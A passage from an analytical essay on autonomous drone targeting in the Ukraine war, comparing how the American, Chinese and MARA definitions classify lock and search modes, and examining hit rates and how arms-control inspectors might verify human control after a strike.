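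This does not match Zhluktenko's account, in which an operator stays in contact through Starlink and the software takes over if the signal fails. Both accounts could be true if the Hornet has two modes, or if the software finds vehicles and an operator approves the attack by satellite. Brown is independent of the maker, but neither he nor Zhluktenko cites a test or a record of a particular mission.

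*Without GPS and constant communication*, a September 2026 article by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, quotes an expert describing a sequence that would cross the American threshold. An operator guides the drone to the area, and if contact fails, the drone searches for the target and identifies it on its own. The expert thinks longer unsupervised flights are too risky, because an error during a 200 km flight could lead the drone to threaten civilians or friendly troops.

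Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, is harder to classify. Ukrainian agents smuggled drones close to Russian air bases in lorries. Ukraine said that when some drones lost their signal, they used AI to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads activated automatically on detecting their targets. Those drones were semi-autonomous if planners had chosen individual parked aircraft beforehand, but they selected their own targets if the software would have accepted any bomber of the right shape. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials told Reuters that the drones had hit up to 20 and destroyed about 10.

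OBOZ.UA's *Украина расширяет применение ИИ на фронте* reported in August 2026 that Ukraine's defence ministry maintains a person makes the final decision to choose and strike a target. In October, РБК-Украина's *Год до войны без людей?* relayed a more careful claim from a Ukrainian arms-industry association, which left room for exceptions by saying that most combat systems keep a human in the loop. 24 Канал's *Федоров раскрыл, как ИИ уже воюет на фронте* reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said in April that a drone can strike by itself after it detects a target. He also described automated gun positions that can hold ground and identify targets.

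A person who approves targets may depend heavily on the software. Мартищенко, in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, quotes a user saying that you may not see the target when the AI spots it a kilometre away and puts a box around it. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers that kilometre in 36 seconds, so the operator has at most that long to decide whether the AI has identified the target correctly.

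### Hit rates and detection rates

Nobody seems to have published a trial in which crews flew the same drones with and without these functions, and the available figures measure different things.

*Товарищ робо-старшина* (2026), published by the Russian state-owned outlet Украина.ру, cites Justin Bronk of the British think tank RUSI as writing in August 2025 that 60–80% of Ukrainian first-person-view drones do not reach their targets. It lists jamming, air defences, small-arms fire and pilots' mistakes as the causes. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in March 2025 that terminal guidance could raise the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to about 70–80%.

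Suppose 100 drones take off without terminal guidance and 30 hit. Another 30 lose their link before the operator has found a target, defenders shoot down 20, and 20 fail in the final approach because of jamming or a pilot's mistake. Perfect terminal guidance would save only the last 20, raising the total to 50 hits. A much higher hit rate would be possible only among drones that had already come close to their targets, and Bondar's figure may describe such a group.

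The example also shows why armies want automatic search. Terminal guidance can't help a drone that loses its link before the operator has marked a target. As jamming reaches further from the front, more drones will lose their links this early, and an army can still use them only if it finds a better link or lets the software look for targets.

Ukraine's ministry said in August that the country's forces used more than 70 systems based on AI and computer vision, and that more than 200 companies were making drones with AI. A program trained on 5 million labelled battlefield images finds 70% of enemy vehicles in video and takes about 2.2 seconds for each, according to OBOZ.UA. The program runs in Delta, the army's battle-management system, so it may perform worse on a small drone's processor.

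The more serious omission is the number of false detections. A program could find 100% of the enemy vehicles on a road by labelling every object there as one. Reuters' sources say performance depends on weather, terrain and jamming, but they give no error rates. Kallenborn points out that Harpy would not mistake a child walking down the street for its target, because the child does not carry a powerful radar. A camera-based system that attacks people could make that mistake.

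### One drone in two modes

Suppose a crew has a drone with a camera, a radio and recognition software that does not learn after it leaves the factory. In lock mode, the operator marks a lorry on the video, and the drone attacks that lorry even if the radio link fails. In search mode, the crew enters a 5 km stretch of road and a list of military vehicle types. The drone flies there, picks a vehicle that matches the list, and dives without an operator approving the target. In this example, jamming cuts the link during the dive in lock mode and on the way to the road in search mode.

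Dickow and colleagues never rated this drone, so the two MARA rows below contain new estimates based on their scales.

| Test | Lock mode | Search mode |
|---|---|---|
| American definition | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous |
| China: lethal | Yes | Yes |
| China: no human control throughout | No | Yes, once the link fails |
| China: impossible to stop | Only in the last seconds | Yes, once the link fails |
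| China: indiscriminate | No | No |
| China: evolves | No | No |
| MARA: human control, 1 to 10 (estimate) | 5 | 9 |
| MARA: mission tasking, 1 to 10 (estimate) | 2 | 5 |

Only the American definition puts the two modes in different categories, because a person selects the lorry in lock mode and the drone selects it in search mode. If two lorries pass each other in the dust, the tracking software in lock mode may follow the wrong one, and the drone then hits a vehicle that nobody selected. The drone is still semi-autonomous under this definition because its users intended it to engage only the lorry they had marked.

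China's definition excludes both modes because the drone is not indiscriminate and doesn't learn in use. Search mode does meet the other three criteria. Neither mode clearly belongs in the "acceptable" class of China's 2022 paper, because nobody can suspend the attack once the link has failed.

The MARA estimates depend on several judgments. Lock mode gets 5 for human control because the software recognises vehicles but a person chooses the target and attacks. If the software only followed a patch of pixels, a rater might give it 2, the score for steering with a joystick and assistance systems. Search mode gets 9, as Harpy did.

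Search mode gets a 5 for mission tasking because the drone distinguishes basic classes of object. But the drone might fail to tell friend from foe, which the scale ranks lower, at 4. Both armies use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles, so correctly identifying a vehicle's model may not reveal which side it belongs to. If the drone does fail at this, a rater who required every lower ability would give search mode less than 5.

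On these estimates, changing modes adds 7 points across the two scales. Both scales count double in MARA, so the total rises by 14 points out of 170, or about 8 percentage points. That takes the drone over the 50% threshold only if it had between 71 and 84 points in lock mode. Harpy, which flies much further than most small drones, scored 80 points in total, so a small drone would probably stay below the threshold in both modes.

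### Having an ability and using it

The table treats the modes separately, but one drone may have both. A regulator who classifies the drone by its abilities would call it autonomous even if its crew never used search mode. The CCW expert group's 2026 characterisation also depends on ability. A regulator who classifies the drone by use would have to reclassify it for each flight.

Judging by ability is simpler, but it is hard to say when a drone gains the ability. Suppose the drone leaves the factory with lock mode only. It already has the camera, the processor and the software that recognises lorries. A short update, with no change to the hardware, might be enough to let it select and attack a lorry without waiting for an operator's mark. A treaty could cover every drone that an update would make autonomous, but this would include most drones with terminal guidance, and Ukraine aims to put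 machine vision on all its front-line drones.

Judging weapons by their use avoids that problem but depends on facts that outsiders can't easily check. When Bloomberg asked the Pentagon about its new targeting doctrine, the Pentagon replied that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The doctrine says future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV. The Pentagon's reply doesn't rule out that some American weapons can select and strike targets autonomously, and Patriot and Phalanx both have automatic modes.

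### What investigators can find after a strike

Kallenborn told Vincent that "the Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". In the example, too, a witness would see the drone dive on a lorry and explode in either mode.

The explosion usually destroys the electronics, so investigators learn more from a drone that crashes or fails to detonate. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in June 2025 that Russia's V2U contains a small Chinese computer with an Nvidia processor designed for AI. With that computer, the drone could run recognition software on board, but lock mode needs a similar computer, so the hardware alone doesn't show which modes the drone offered. Investigators could find that out if they also recovered the software. To learn which mode the crew had used, they would need a settings file or a log, which the maker may have encrypted.

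Video is also weak evidence, because armies choose which clips to release. A box around a vehicle may mean an operator marked it or the software found it. Another of UNN's experts says AI target selection is visible practically every time Ukraine shows long-range strikes on Russian supply lines, but viewers can't see whether a person approved the target.

The absence of a radio signal is also ambiguous. The drone might have been searching by itself, or jamming might have cut the link after an operator marked the target. Some drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable, which lets a pilot control them all the way to the target without any radio transmission.

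### Logs and inspections

One remedy is to require armies to keep evidence that a person controlled each attack, as the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in 2013 in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*. To protect secrets, armies would deposit a hash of each record instead of publishing it. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing any part of the file changes the hash. An inspector who later received the file could therefore check that nobody had altered it since the deposit.

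This could work quite well for terminal guidance, because the most important evidence is on the ground. The control station can save the image on which the operator marked the lorry, along with the time and the operator's identity, so the record survives even if the drone is destroyed. In search mode there would be no such image. An army could also leave out flights it wanted to hide, so it would need to number its drones and account for each one it launched.

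A hash proves that a file has not changed since the hash was deposited, but an army could stage the recording before then. A record that the operator marked a target would not show whether the operator had examined it or just accepted a box drawn by the software. An army at war may also refuse to hand over anything. The traceability requirement that the CCW expert group dropped in September 2026 could have supported a duty to keep logs.

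Inspectors could also test drones before anyone uses them. If 5% of a stockpile had a hidden search mode, inspectors who tested 60 drones chosen at random would find at least one with it about 95% of the time. The sample would not have to be much bigger for a very large stockpile, which matters because Russia plans to build 7.3 million first-person-view drones in 2026, according to Ukrainian estimates relayed by Украина.ру. Getting access would be harder, since the sample is random only if inspectors can reach every store. Their result would also be out of date as soon as a crew installed new software.

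Manufacturers could slow such changes by building drones that accept only digitally signed updates, and inspectors could keep a hash of the approved version. But the government that owned the drones could order the manufacturer to sign a different version, and front-line workshops might replace the onboard computer.

Another approach is to rely more on rules whose results investigators can see. A 2021 Red Cross statement, which Rešlová also reprints, proposed limiting the targets, duration and area of autonomous attacks and keeping them away from civilians. Investigators can often establish what a drone hit and where. However, these limits apply only to autonomous weapons, so a government accused of breaking them could claim that an operator had chosen the target. The proposed ban on using autonomous weapons against people has the same weakness. If a Kargu-2 killed a soldier in Libya, his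 body would not show whether a person had chosen to attack him.
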